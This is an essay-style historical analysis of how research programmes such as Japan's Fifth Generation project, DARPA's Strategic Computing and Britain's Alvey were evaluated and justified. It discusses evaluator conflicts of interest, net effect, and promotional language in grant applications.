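DARPA had commissioned the history in 1992. Stephen Squires, who ran the computing office at the time, wanted the historians to rely mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues. DARPA's agents then spent months insisting on a manuscript that the agency would find acceptable, while Roland's university insisted on the historians' best effort. Howard Frank, a later head of the office, decided to cancel the project because he thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help DARPA's enemies.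 He agreed to keep paying after meeting the historians, but then changed his mind again. Roland and his university covered the shortfall.

The historians had reason to be annoyed with DARPA, and they never saw all the files they asked for. But Roland says he found no sign of a cover-up, and former employees gave them better documents from their attics and garages than the agency did. Their independence makes the book more credible than a DARPA-approved history. Any funder that pays for its own final evaluation faces Frank's dilemma, which he met when the work was already well under way. An agency can avoid most of it by giving an outside body the evaluation money and the files at the start of a programme, before anyone knows whether the findings will be welcome.

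## Net effect and the evaluation of Japan's Fifth Generation project

The institute that ran Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project also organised the June 1992 workshop where foreign researchers evaluated it. Most of these researchers had worked with the institute before, and most praised it. Bibel called the project an outstanding success but, in the same report, put its economic impact at "probably close to zero".

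He was judging its net effect, meaning what had changed because of it. The Fifth Generation project is a hard case for this standard because by 1992 ordinary computers had caught up with some of the special machines it had built.

### What the ministry announced in 1981

Planning began in 1979. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body supported by government and industry, set up a committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo to study the computers Japan would need in the 1990s. The committee presented its preliminary report at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981. JIPDEC (1982) published a summary in English, along with a transcript of the closing discussion.

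The planners wanted computers that could:

- accept speech, pictures and documents, and converse in everyday language
- learn, associate ideas and draw inferences from stored knowledge
- write their own programs from a description of what the user required
- translate between languages

The machines' intelligence would "approach that of a human being". The planners expected people to use them widely in the 1990s, and hoped they would raise productivity in farming, fishing and public services, save energy and help Japan cope with an ageing population. The planners gave no test for the most general parts of this grand promise. For example, they did not explain how anyone would recognise a computer that had learned to associate ideas.

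The sponsor was the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). One of its officials, S. Okamatsu, told the conference that the work would take ten years, in three stages:

1. Three years to develop the basic technology.
2. Four years to build subsystems.
3. Three years to combine the subsystems into a prototype.

MITI had only ¥15 million for planning that year. It wanted ¥500 million for the project's first year and about ¥10 billion for the first stage, and Okamatsu admitted he was arguing with the finance ministry about it every day. The project eventually cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). That is less than half of what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing.

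The project's central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), opened in 1982 with Kazuhiro Fuchi as research director. Most of its researchers came from Japanese companies, stayed for three years and then went back.

### Three lines of logic

Fuchi wanted to base everything on logic programming. In this style of programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Kowalski, in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, saw uses for it in AI, databases and software specification, and thought it well suited to machines with many processors. A complete program can be as short as this:

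```
parent(aiko, ben).
parent(ben, chie).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines state that Aiko is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Chie. The third is a rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks whether Aiko is Chie's grandparent, the computer takes three steps:

1. It matches the question to the rule, with Aiko as X and Chie as Z. It now has to find a Y who is Aiko's child and Chie's parent.
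2. It matches the first condition to the first fact, which makes Ben the Y.
3. It matches the second condition to the second fact, and answers yes.

Each match counts as one logical inference, and engineers measured the speed of these machines in logical inferences per second (LIPS). When the project began, the best systems ran at about 40,000 LIPS, enough to answer this question 13,000 times a second. The project's target was 100 million LIPS, or 33 million answers a second.

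LIPS is a crude measure because it counts inferences per second, regardless of whether they are useful. If two programs make inferences equally fast, they get the same score even if one needs a thousand to solve a problem and the other needs ten. The target was at least clear, unlike the promise about human intelligence, and anyone could check whether it had been met.

### How the aims changed

ICOT at first worked mainly on computers and databases built for logic. Spoken conversation and picture understanding, which had attracted much attention in 1981, became less important. Bibel writes that the project dropped some less central topics for good reasons, which he does not list. By 1992 the project's main subject was parallel inference, in which many processors work on a logic program at once.

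The choice of language also changed what the project was trying to do. David Warren of Bristol, whose earlier version of Prolog at Edinburgh had influenced the project, was one of the foreign evaluators. He recalls in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that the original proposal seemed to call for a language with at least Prolog's basic abilities. ICOT instead built its software on KL1, which, unlike Prolog, has no built-in search.

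Suppose that, in the family example, Aiko has a second child, Dai, who has no children. If a Prolog system tries Dai first, it finds no connection to Chie, goes back and tries Ben. A KL1 program commits to one alternative and never returns to the others, so a programmer who wants a search has to write it. An inference in KL1 therefore does slightly less than one in Prolog.

Clark (1992), a logic programming researcher at Imperial College in London, was more sympathetic to KL1 in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*. An operating system consists of many processes that run at the same time and send each other messages. Clark argued that when ICOT made its choice, no other kind of logic language could express such processes and also offer a hope of running efficiently on many processors. Warren replied, in effect, that KL1 was too low-level for most users and too high-level to be the base layer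 for everything else.

ICOT reached its speed target. Warren credits it with more than 100 million inferences a second, a more than thousandfold improvement, and calls this remarkable given that large parallel machines hardly existed in 1981. The project built five different parallel inference machines and an operating system, PIMOS, with about 133,000 lines of KL1. Researchers used them for circuit design, molecular biology, legal reasoning and theorem proving. Overbeek, who had not expected much from the theorem-proving work, says in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92* that one program proved a previously open theorem.

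Warren thought the project was too rigid because its duration, stages, milestones and hardware were all decided in advance. Bibel praised it for keeping the same goals for so long. They were probably thinking of different goals. The speed target and the commitment to logic survived for ten years, while the more human abilities in the 1981 plan shrank or disappeared. This is a familiar danger with milestones, since a laboratory that is short of time will protect the targets that will be measured.

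### The guests and their ties

The workshop took place at the Tokyo Prince Hotel on 3 June 1992, with Fuchi chairing the evaluation of his own project. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* names 21 guests from abroad, nearly all from universities, research institutes and public agencies. It gives the event's purposes as collecting opinions and thanking the guests for their cooperation and encouragement over ten years.

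Ten guests each spoke for ten minutes and took questions for five. Afterwards, MITI officials discussed their plan to give the software away. The session was closed to outsiders so that people could speak freely. Japanese scientists evaluating the project for MITI also attended, and the organisers said the comments would influence the final report.

Bibel disclosed that he had known Fuchi since 1979 and shared his vision of logic. In 1990 he spent two weeks at ICOT while it was planning its last stage, and encouraged the planners to emphasise automated theorem proving, his own subject. He admitted that readers might consider his judgment biased, but asked what was wrong with sharing a vision in science.

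There is nothing wrong with believing that logic is the right foundation for computing, but the belief affects the evaluation, because somebody who already holds it will value a demonstration of it more highly than somebody who doesn't. Bibel was also assessing, in part, the results of his own advice.

Others had similar connections:

- Philip Treleaven of University College London had worked at ICOT for a short time. He was not on the guest list but sent a report two weeks later. Moto-oka, in *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, the proceedings of the 1981 conference, includes both him and Bibel among the six invited lecturers.
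- Hervé Gallaire had led the European Computer-Industry Research Centre (ECRC), which three European manufacturers had set up to do similar work. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, hoped that his concern for ECRC's reputation would not distort his comments.
- Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States had visited ICOT as part of a joint project and helped to install its workstations at Argonne.
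- Evan Tick of the University of Oregon had held the first grant in an American scheme for visitors to ICOT, and described his position as an "insider's view".

Alain Michard of INRIA, the French computing institute, was an exception. He had never dealt directly with ICOT's researchers before, and he studied how people use computers.

Shapiro (1992), an Israeli logic programming researcher, gave the frankest account of the meeting. It looked to him like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials who attended, as members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and urge MITI to keep ICOT open. As far as he knew, they had not coordinated their talks, and he wondered whether such uniform opinions might be sensible after all.

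They may have been, but the agreement is weak evidence for it. ICOT had invited people who had encouraged the project, so they were unlikely to disagree much. Several also had something to gain. Shapiro proposed that ICOT give about 50 outside research groups ¥10 million a year each, and Warren wrote that his group would like to collaborate with ICOT or its successor.

The reports still have some value. Few people understood the work well enough to judge it, and most of those who did were in the same small field. But the evaluators' many criticisms deserve more weight than their praise, because criticising the project went against their interests.

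### What the evaluators counted

Bibel judged the project favourably because of three technical results. It had shown that one logical language could serve for both hardware and software, that parallel machines could run programs in that language much faster, and that programmers could use this approach to produce reliable software quickly. He thought the project had also brought Japanese computer scientists into the international community as equals.

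Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called the project a major success for reasons that had little to do with logic. He believed that it had made Japanese companies take software seriously, changed how European governments organised research, and produced a plan that was still a useful "road map". He thought that replacing every reference to logic in the plan with neural networks would produce something almost identical to Japan's next computing programme. He meant this as praise, but a plan that fits two such different technologies equally well cannot have given much guidance on which to choose.

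Warren compared ICOT with similar institutes: ECRC, the Swedish Institute of Computer Science (SICS) and an American industrial consortium called MCC. He judged that ICOT had achieved about as much as they had and that the project was a considerable success. Comparing ICOT with its peers is a practical substitute for knowing what would have happened without the project. But Warren gave no budgets, so we cannot tell whether ICOT achieved as much for its money.

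Another contributor, in a separate *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, judged the project by Fuchi's research plan for parallel inference rather than by the wider vision. This was generous, because the plan covered the part of the promise that ICOT had worked on most.

Shapiro judged ICOT against two goals he had recorded in a 1982 report on the project: to build an integrated and useful system, and to raise Japan's prestige through original research. He thought it had fully achieved both. But its supporters had also hoped that by 1992 they would have proved logic programming better than the alternatives and that commercial applications would be well on their way. Neither had happened. ICOT's applications showed that the approach was practical, but its own teams had developed them in artificial conditions, and Shapiro wanted to see applications developed by people who needed them.

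Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, asked a series of questions and answered each in a few words.

| Stevens's question | His answer |
|---|---|
| Can one build a whole, useful computing system on logic programming? | Yes |
| Is it so much easier to use that people will switch to it immediately? | No |
| Does special hardware give knowledge-based systems a speed advantage over general hardware? | No |
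| Can the approach serve a variety of applications? | Probably yes |
| Is the world likely to adopt it as a major alternative for non-numerical computing? | Probably no |
| Can it affect society as much as numerical computing did in the 1950s and 1960s? | Too early to tell |
| Did the project give Japan new visibility in computer science? | Absolutely yes |

Stevens's report is the most useful of the reports for a funder, because a reader can disagree with one answer without rejecting the rest. He also insisted that a negative result in basic research is not a failure, and he thought Japan had been the only country willing to fund the research that produced these answers.

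Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, admired the parallel machines and the language but was less impressed by the applications. He thought researchers elsewhere had done similar things on more traditional computers, and the demonstrations did not clearly show him what ICOT's system had added. Michard, the evaluator with the fewest ties, thus raised the central question about net effect, although he was not trying to apply that standard.

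### How a success can have no economic impact

Bibel's two statements are compatible because the first concerns everything that changed because of the project, including scientific knowledge, people's skills and Japan's reputation, while the second concerns the money that anyone had made or saved by 1992. He considered it senseless to judge basic research by its economic impact so soon, and expected that the impact would probably be enormous in the long run.

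This is a reasonable position, but a funder can learn little from a lack of economic impact after ten years, because research that will have an impact after 20 years may have none by then either. To distinguish it from research that will never have one, an evaluator needs some earlier sign that other people find the results useful.

One possible sign of the project's effect is whether the companies that knew the technology best adopted it. Japan's computer manufacturers had lent ICOT their engineers and built parts of its machines, so they were well placed to judge. Gallaire had never believed that the whole grand plan would succeed, but he had expected some "actual use" by the end, and was disappointed that the manufacturers did not appear to be using the technology in their own computers. He thought they would later draw on the skills their engineers had learned. That may well be true and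 would be a real benefit, though a much smaller one than a new generation of computers.

### The claim that commercial success was never the goal

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, go further than Bibel. They reply to the project's critics that stronger industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". They say the main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that the project fulfilled it.

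Part of this defence dates from the start of the project. Fuchi (1983), in *The direction the FGCS Project will take*, wrote that it had "no commercial objectives". Okamatsu promised the 1981 conference a prototype in ten years, but not a product. He said government support would be limited to basic research and development, in fields where commercial use was a long way off and the risks were too great for private firms.

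The 1981 plan, however, contradicts the claim about competitiveness. The planners listed helping Japan to meet international competition among the roles that computers would play in the 1990s. They also wrote that the project would help the Japanese computer industry to develop more creative technology and would give the country "bargaining power". They expected the new computers to be in wide use within the decade, which would almost certainly have required someone to manufacture and sell them.

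Foreign guests at the conference saw the project's commercial side at once. Norbert Szyperski, who headed a West German computing research centre, called its name "a very good marketing idea" and suspected the project might become big business.

MITI therefore seems to have funded the project for commercial reasons without a commercial deliverable. An evaluator in 1992 could fairly excuse the lack of products, since nobody had promised any by then. Manufacturers' lack of interest is harder to excuse, because the planners had offered a stronger computer industry as one of the benefits.

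I. Toda of NTT, Japan's telephone company, had also warned them at the conference that turning basic research into commercial products takes more than ten times as much effort as the research itself. If cost is roughly proportional to effort, this would have required over ¥540 billion on top of the cost of the project, and the plan included no such sum.

At the same session, P.J. Riganati of the US National Bureau of Standards asked the planners to publish a formal list of what the project was not. Such a list could have prevented much of the later argument. If it had included "not a commercial product" and "not a computer that understands speech as people do", the newspapers would have had less reason to be disappointed in 1992, though the finance ministry might also have been less willing to fund the project.

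### What would have happened without the project

None of the evaluators estimated the net effect in any detail, and Bibel, who chose the standard, mostly listed what the project had produced. Estimating the net effect also requires subtracting what would have existed without the project. The result differs for the machines, the software, the people and the programmes abroad.

Before building parallel computers, ICOT made workstations called PSI machines, with hardware designed for logic programs. Warren reports that by 1992 advanced commercial processors matched or outperformed them. Clark says that the latest Prolog software performed comparably on ordinary $5,000 workstations, which also ran many other programs.

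Special machines often suffer this fate, and simple arithmetic shows why. If a special machine is *k* times faster than an ordinary one, and ordinary machines double in speed every *d* years, the advantage lasts

*d* × log₂ *k* years

If *k* is 10 and *d* is two years, the advantage lasts about 6.6 years. If the engineers choose their components at the start and take four years to build the machine, its users benefit for about 2.6 years. Making the special machine 20 times faster instead of 10 would add only two years.

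Bibel accepted that general-purpose machines might improve fast enough to cancel the advantage of specialised ones, but he remained convinced that specialised machines would eventually outperform them. The PSI machines made almost no net difference to the speed available to users in 1992.

It is harder to say the same of the parallel machines, because nobody had compared them with commercial multiprocessors. Warren thought the commercial machines might come close to the same performance if somebody moved ICOT's software to them. Clark asked ICOT to try this before claiming to have the most powerful symbol processing in the world.

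Bibel's main evidence was that some programs ran almost *n* times faster on *n* processors. This is impressive engineering, but it compares ICOT's machine with itself. Suppose a program takes 1,000 seconds on one of its processors and 12.5 seconds on 100 of them, an 80-fold speed-up. If a good conventional program on a commercial computer solves the same problem in 15 seconds, ICOT's machine saves the user only 2.5 seconds. Warren wrote more generally in his recommendations that ICOT needed to show that its applications performed better than they would by other methods with comparable effort.

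Gallaire suggested that ICOT write a payroll package and compare it with ordinary software on speed, running costs, and the time needed to develop, maintain and adapt it. The test would also have checked Bibel's claim that logic made programmers more productive "by orders of magnitude", for which he gave no measurements.

The case for a net effect is stronger for the project's software and science. The language at the core of KL1 simplified ideas from two earlier languages, Parlog and Concurrent Prolog, so other researchers would probably have continued along the same lines without Japan. But it is hard to imagine anyone else paying for a complete operating system written in a logic language. Warren compared this to climbing Everest, which opens people's minds to what is possible but brings little immediate economic benefit.

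The software had few users outside the project because it ran only on ICOT's machines. MITI's decision to give it away was generous, but nearly everyone at the workshop pointed out that people would first need a version for ordinary computers. ICOT had also published too little documentation for outsiders to repeat its experiments. A funder that wants others to benefit from a project can avoid both problems at little expense by asking for portable software and a manual from the start.

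Ishikawa puts the number of young engineers at about 100. Bibel, who also counted researchers in companies and universities, wrote of hundreds. Tick, who watched some of them at work, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that the training might be among the project's most important effects. ICOT gave its staff email, contact with engineers from rival companies, links with universities and encouragement to publish abroad, all of which were unusual in Japanese companies in the early 1980s.

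Without the project, these engineers would still have worked in good industrial laboratories and learned other things there, though they would probably have met fewer foreigners and published less. Tick noticed that several ICOT researchers had left their employers, which was rare in a country where people expected a job for life, but he attributed this partly to wider changes in Japan.

Treleaven was less careful. He credited the project's launch with leading Japanese firms to move major resources into software, and said that Japan's software industry had overtaken Europe's during the 1980s. Much of this might have happened anyway, because Japan already had an excellent hardware industry that needed software. He offered no comparison that would separate the project's effect from the effect of that existing demand.

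Bibel, Warren, Stevens and Treleaven all describe large research programmes in Europe and the United States as responses to the Japanese announcement. If they are right, this was one of the project's largest effects, and the announcement alone would have been enough to produce it. MITI's spending over the following ten years added little to it. Counting these programmes as a Japanese success is also odd, since they were meant to help other countries compete with Japan. An evaluator has to decide whose benefit counts, and Bibel considered the whole world's, though a Japanese taxpayer might have preferred a different answer.

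Finally, the money could have paid for something else. American AI researchers were using LISP, and Toda had advised the planners in 1981 to build systems for particular applications first and let a general machine emerge from them. Treleaven therefore overstated the case when he defended the choice of logic by arguing that there was no alternative at the time, since neural networks were "a good seven years away". ICOT could also have developed its software on commercial computers, and several evaluators thought it had spent too much on hardware.

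On this evidence the project had a positive net effect, mostly through the people it trained and the research it stimulated in one branch of computer science. "Outstanding" seems too generous, because the hardware took a large share of the effort and had the smallest lasting advantage, and a smaller, more flexible institute could probably have produced the benefits with the best evidence for less money.

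### How Britain evaluated Alvey

Britain's Alvey programme, one of the responses to Japan's project, ran for about five years from 1983. It paid for joint research by companies and universities into microchips, software, knowledge-based systems and computers that are easier to use. The budget was about £350 million, of which the government provided £200 million and industry the rest.

The government appointed researchers at the universities of Sussex and Manchester to evaluate the programme while it was still running. They were specialists in science policy and had no computing work of their own to promote. They surveyed and interviewed the participants, asking among other things what the firms would have done without the money. Evaluators call the difference the money made "additionality", which is net effect at the scale of a single project.

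Without the funding, a firm might have dropped the research, or done it later, on a smaller scale or without a university. The net effect of the funding would be different in each case.

Firms also have a reason to overstate the subsidy's effect, since admitting that the work would have gone ahead anyway could hurt their chances of getting another. The evaluators could reduce this bias by questioning many people and comparing what firms said with what they did, but not remove it. A survey of participants also provides little evidence about firms that received no subsidy, which might have made just as much progress.

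The final report on Alvey, published in 1991, was mixed. The programme had achieved many of its technical aims and persuaded firms and universities to work together, but it had not restored the competitive position of the British information technology industry. Treleaven similarly listed strong links between companies and universities among the Japanese project's effects in Europe.

Both countries got useful research and better-connected researchers, but not the industrial gains that had helped to justify the spending. The British evaluators could say so more plainly, partly because they had treated competitiveness as one of the programme's aims. The evaluators in Tokyo could choose their own standards, and most chose ones the project had met.

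Another advantage of Alvey as a test of value was that firms had to contribute their own money. A company that pays half the cost of a project presumably expects something from it. But this rule favours research with quick returns. When Warren considered whether Britain might help continue ICOT's work, he noted that the Department of Trade and Industry would require British industry to pay half, and thought most firms would find the likely benefits too distant.

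## Why inflated claims pass review

The evaluators in Tokyo judged claims that Japan's finance ministry had accepted ten years earlier, when it agreed to fund the work. There is a fuller record of how a funder came to accept such claims for Strategic Computing, because its managers later told historians what they had said to win support and how much of it they believed. On 8 December 1983, President Reagan signed the law that funded the programme, about two years after Robert Kahn suggested the research to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper.

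There are four common explanations for why inflated claims pass review. The funder needs a bold promise to win its own budget, the funder accepts the existence of a foreign rival in place of evidence, the experts have a stake in the answer, and nobody checks at the end whether the promise was kept. All four apply to Strategic Computing, but only in part.

### How Cooper sold Strategic Computing

An agency that judges researchers' promises must also make promises to the officials and politicians who set its budget. Cooper first sought opinions on Kahn's idea. University researchers welcomed it, partly because new money would help all of them, but companies were unenthusiastic. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper thought the companies lacked vision and decided that DARPA itself would have to push the new technology into industry.

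The historians doubt Cooper's explanation, because American computer firms were then setting up a joint company to research many of the same problems. They suspect that the firms disliked government red tape and thought the results too distant. If so, Cooper saw the firms' reluctance as a fault in them when it was a useful warning about timing.

He and his superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, then asked the Defense Science Board, an advisory body, to study the military uses of advanced computers. DARPA paid for the study, and a DARPA manager served as its secretary. One purpose of the study was to win support for the programme inside the Pentagon.

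Cooper also sounded out members of Congress privately. They liked the idea, but told him that a request for $600 million or $700 million would need a clear and forceful case. The case changed a lot over the next year.

| Draft | Foreign rival | Military uses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | Japan | One or two at most within six years | $648 million to $730 million over six years |
| May 1983 | Soviet Union | Three, mostly in a later second phase | $689 million for the first phase |
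| October 1983 | Japan, whose "Fifth Generation" the title echoed | Three, which now drove the rest of the research | About $600 million for the first phase |

The price hardly changed, even as the reasons for paying it did. This suggests that Kahn and Cooper had decided on the research, and roughly how much to spend on it, before they decided how to justify it.

They also adjusted the argument to the audience, telling researchers mainly about better equipment and new money, and generals and admirals about machines that would help them fight. The group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility attacked the plan as a way to build "killer robots", which only improved the plan's standing in the Pentagon. At a conference in 1985, a participant called the programme a success already because "We've got the money".

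Cooper's named machines and dates did at least make the plan easier to judge, since anyone could check later whether the machines existed.

Agency heads do not welcome every promise that brings in money. Cooper and DeLauer both doubted that Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles, could work, and feared that it would take money from better programmes. They moved the related research out of DARPA, but Cooper still defended the initiative before a Senate committee. An official in his position finds it much harder to question a promise publicly than to refuse it in private.

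### Japan as a reason to spend

The argument that worked best in Congress was that Japan was a threat in AI, which Cooper did not believe. He and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind the Americans and had chosen the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told the historians. He said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with politicians, and had gone to Japan partly to collect material for it.

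Congress was already worried. In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. The book warned that Japan was about to take over AI as it had other American inventions. Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing" and recommended DARPA as one of the agencies that could respond. Some computer scientists considered him alarmist and called him Chicken Little.

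In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper had asked for $50 million to start Strategic Computing, and Battista recommended substantially more. Their exchange about Japan did not address whether DARPA's researchers could build a self-driving vehicle.

The Japanese announcement led fairly directly to a British programme. British officials and researchers attended the Tokyo conference in October 1981, and the government then set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, which recommended the research programme that took his name. The committee reported in 1982, before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out, so the announcement was enough to prompt the recommendation without the book.

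Japan was only one of the European Commission's reasons for proposing ESPRIT, the European information technology programme that began its main phase in 1984. The Commission had been discussing joint research with Europe's twelve largest electronics firms since about 1980, when American companies were at least as great a worry as Japanese ones. Japan's Fifth Generation project made it easier to win support for ESPRIT, but the Commission would probably have proposed something similar without it. The Japanese planners had also cited international competition to justify their project, so each government could cite the others as a reason for its own programme.

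Rivalry can be a legitimate reason to spend money. Japanese firms had captured most of the market for memory chips, and American politicians had some reason to fear a repeat. A rival may also raise the value of success. Suppose a programme costs $600 million, has a 20 per cent chance of working and would be worth $2 billion if it did. Its expected value is $400 million, less than it costs, so a funder should refuse. If a foreign competitor makes success worth $4 billion, the expected value rises to $800 million and the programme is worth funding.

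But the rival has not changed the 20 per cent chance of success. If the true chance is 5 per cent, the expected value is only $200 million, even with the rival. Politicians who used Japan's success in chips to predict its success in AI were guessing at Japan's chances and ignoring America's. They also guessed wrong. Roland and Shiman conclude that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the next ten years.

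American officials dropped the argument about competitiveness when it no longer suited their audience. In January 1990, agencies seeking White House support for a high-performance computing programme agreed to speak of the country's needs instead, because the Bush administration disliked anything that sounded like industrial policy.

### Experts with a stake in the answer

DARPA's computing office, IPTO, and the laboratories it funded were so close that it was hard to say who directed whom. "The guys who ran IPTO were ourselves," said Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon. After a DARPA meeting in 1980, Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote his colleagues a 16-page report on how the agency worked. He attached a seating plan of the dinner that marked everyone with an MIT connection.

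The researchers who had given Kahn the dates for the 1983 plan came mostly from this circle, and they knew they might receive the money. Feigenbaum also had a stake, because DARPA had supported his research for years and he had helped found IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, the two companies DARPA later paid to write a general expert-system tool.

However, people with a stake do not always exaggerate. The vision researchers expected DARPA contracts, yet they gave cautious dates for the land vehicle. Researchers who will have to meet a deadline have a reason to ask for a late one, whereas those who are only describing the future of their field are freer to be optimistic.

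Two experts in the Defense Science Board's study openly doubted that AI was as ready for use as the plan suggested. Frederick Brooks had led the software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett was president of MITRE, a company that had grown out of an air defence project. Everett wanted the armed forces to put more effort into understanding their problems. Brooks thought the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative" over what was feasible, and recommended building on powerful microcomputers, which companies were already improving for the commercial market. That was good advice, since cheap workstations soon replaced much of the special equipment that AI researchers used.

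The board reported in December 1984, a year after Reagan had signed the law. It endorsed the programme and put the two men's doubts deep inside the report. DARPA had found competent sceptics, but their views came too late for Congress to use in its decision. In this case, the delay did more harm than any shortage of independent experts.

### How the programme disappeared

Strategic Computing was supposed to produce a broad base of machine intelligence by 1993. DARPA never told Congress whether it had done so. The programme faded out in stages:

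1. DARPA published its last annual report on the programme in 1988.
2. In 1989 Stephen Squires, who managed the research on parallel computers, drafted a plan for a second phase. It demoted machine intelligence from the programme's main goal to a topic within software. DARPA never released the plan.
3. In March 1990 the agency's director, Craig Fields, testified at the annual budget hearings without mentioning the programme by name.
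4. In 1991 DARPA split its computing office into one office for software and another for hardware, and the programme vanished from the agency's telephone directory.
5. On 30 June 1993 the programme ended. "Only the accountants noticed," according to Roland and Shiman.

The most successful part of Strategic Computing, its parallel computers, moved into a new federal programme. From 1987 Squires aimed for a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. Other agencies also wanted faster computers for science, and in 1989 the White House science office published a joint plan that would add $151 million to federal spending in its first year and nearly $600 million in its fifth. The plan justified the machines by citing "grand challenges" such as predicting the climate and designing drugs. These problems mostly needed fast arithmetic, so they suited the computers DARPA already had.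 In 1991 Congress passed a law to support the programme. In August 1993, two months after Strategic Computing ended, its pyramid diagram reappeared in a document about high-performance computing.

Squires and his colleagues can fairly reply that they did what good managers should do. They dropped a goal researchers could not reach and put the money into work that was succeeding, and computers did pass a trillion operations a second. A rule that forced every programme to pursue its original promise to the end would waste a lot of money.

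An agency can change its goal openly. If DARPA had explained the change in 1989, Congress could have asked, before approving an even larger programme, why general expert systems had failed. DARPA also lost credit for its speech and language research, which had met its targets.

In May 1993, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, criticised DARPA for emphasising hardware over software and for rarely buying machines from its favoured suppliers' rivals. Squires lost his post that August. But the auditors were examining the purchase of parallel computers, and Congress did not go on to ask what had become of machine intelligence. Roland later had to file a freedom of information request to learn that the programme had cost $1,000,417,775.68.

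DARPA had long had a rule that should have prevented this. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, expected programme managers to answer eight questions before he approved their plans. One was what the risks were. Another, quoted in Cheney and Van Atta's *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, was "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?" Strategic Computing's yearly demonstrations served as mid-term exams, but nobody outside DARPA was responsible for setting a final one.

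An agency has little reason to volunteer for such a review. By some estimates, as many as 85 per cent of DARPA's projects fail, which may be reasonable for risky research but is awkward to explain at a budget hearing. Cheney and Van Atta note that DARPA, like most organisations, publicises its successes more than its failures. A politician who hears only about the successes will overestimate the chance that the next large promise comes true. Roland and Shiman suggest that Congress should require a review after every programme of this size.

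### When a promise becomes a requirement

The sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip offered a more general explanation in the 1990s. In their account, a promise about a technology changes its role once enough people accept it:

1. Researchers announce that a technology could do something valuable.
2. Sponsors and firms put the promise into their plans.
3. The plans turn it into a list of things that researchers must now deliver.
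4. Other people have to respond, because ignoring a future that everyone else expects looks negligent.

Inflated claims can pass review without anyone being dishonest, and people may act on a promise they privately doubt. Cooper, for example, thought Japan's Fifth Generation project was no great threat, but members of Congress believed in it, so he needed an answer to it.

The October 1983 plan contains the third step almost word for word. It states that "Applications drive requirements of intelligent functions", which in turn set requirements for computers and microchips. Kahn's first draft had described a military machine as something the research might later make possible. In the plan, thirteen months later, the machine was the reason vision software had to reach a certain speed by a certain year.

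The account's weakness is that it fits success and failure equally well. A shared expectation can collapse, or it can come true because everyone works towards it, as happened when chip makers planned their factories around the prediction that chips would keep improving at a steady rate. The account explains why people commit to a promise, but it does not help a funder tell beforehand which promises will come true.

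Strategic Computing also suggests that the requirement binds some parties more than others. Martin Marietta, which built the land vehicle, had to meet its speed targets or risk its contract. DARPA had made the larger promise but could drop it without asking anyone.

### Promotional words in grant applications

Few researchers have to sell a programme to Congress, but most have to apply for grants, and there are quantitative studies of grant applications. Most of these studies come from medicine, which has large public records of grants, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

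Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, studied the summaries of 901,717 successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1985 to 2020. They counted a word as promotional if a neutral one could replace it without changing the information in the sentence, such as "revolutionary" where "different" would do. They found 130 such adjectives that had become more common. Because the study included only successful applications, it could not show whether these words helped applicants win grants.

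*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared the full text of successful and unsuccessful applications. It covered 9,096 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and 2,439 that researchers at Northwestern University had sent to the NIH. Promotional words made up an average of 1.02 per cent of the text in successful Novo Nordisk applications and 0.98 per cent in unsuccessful ones, a difference of about one word per application. For the NIH applications, the figures were 0.93 and 0.89 per cent.

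The link looked stronger after the researchers allowed for differences such as the applicants' publications and earlier grants. One extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 47 per cent higher odds of success at Novo Nordisk and 51 per cent higher odds at the NIH. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of success rises by less than these percentages. The foundation funded 17.4 per cent of applications. An applicant with that chance who used 0.4 percentage points more promotional words, a typical difference between applications, would have a chance of about 19.7 per cent. The estimated chance rose from 14 per cent for the least promotional applications to 22 per cent for the most promotional.

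Qiu and colleagues found that an applicant's record mattered more than the wording. But promotional words were also more common in the largest funding requests, where a funder has the most to lose, than in the smallest (1.1 per cent against 0.9).

Reviewers who favour applications with promotional language may be responding to the ideas themselves, since a researcher with a new idea has a good reason to call it new. Peng and colleagues reported in a 2024 study that applications with more promotional language were also more novel, and that the resulting papers received more citations.

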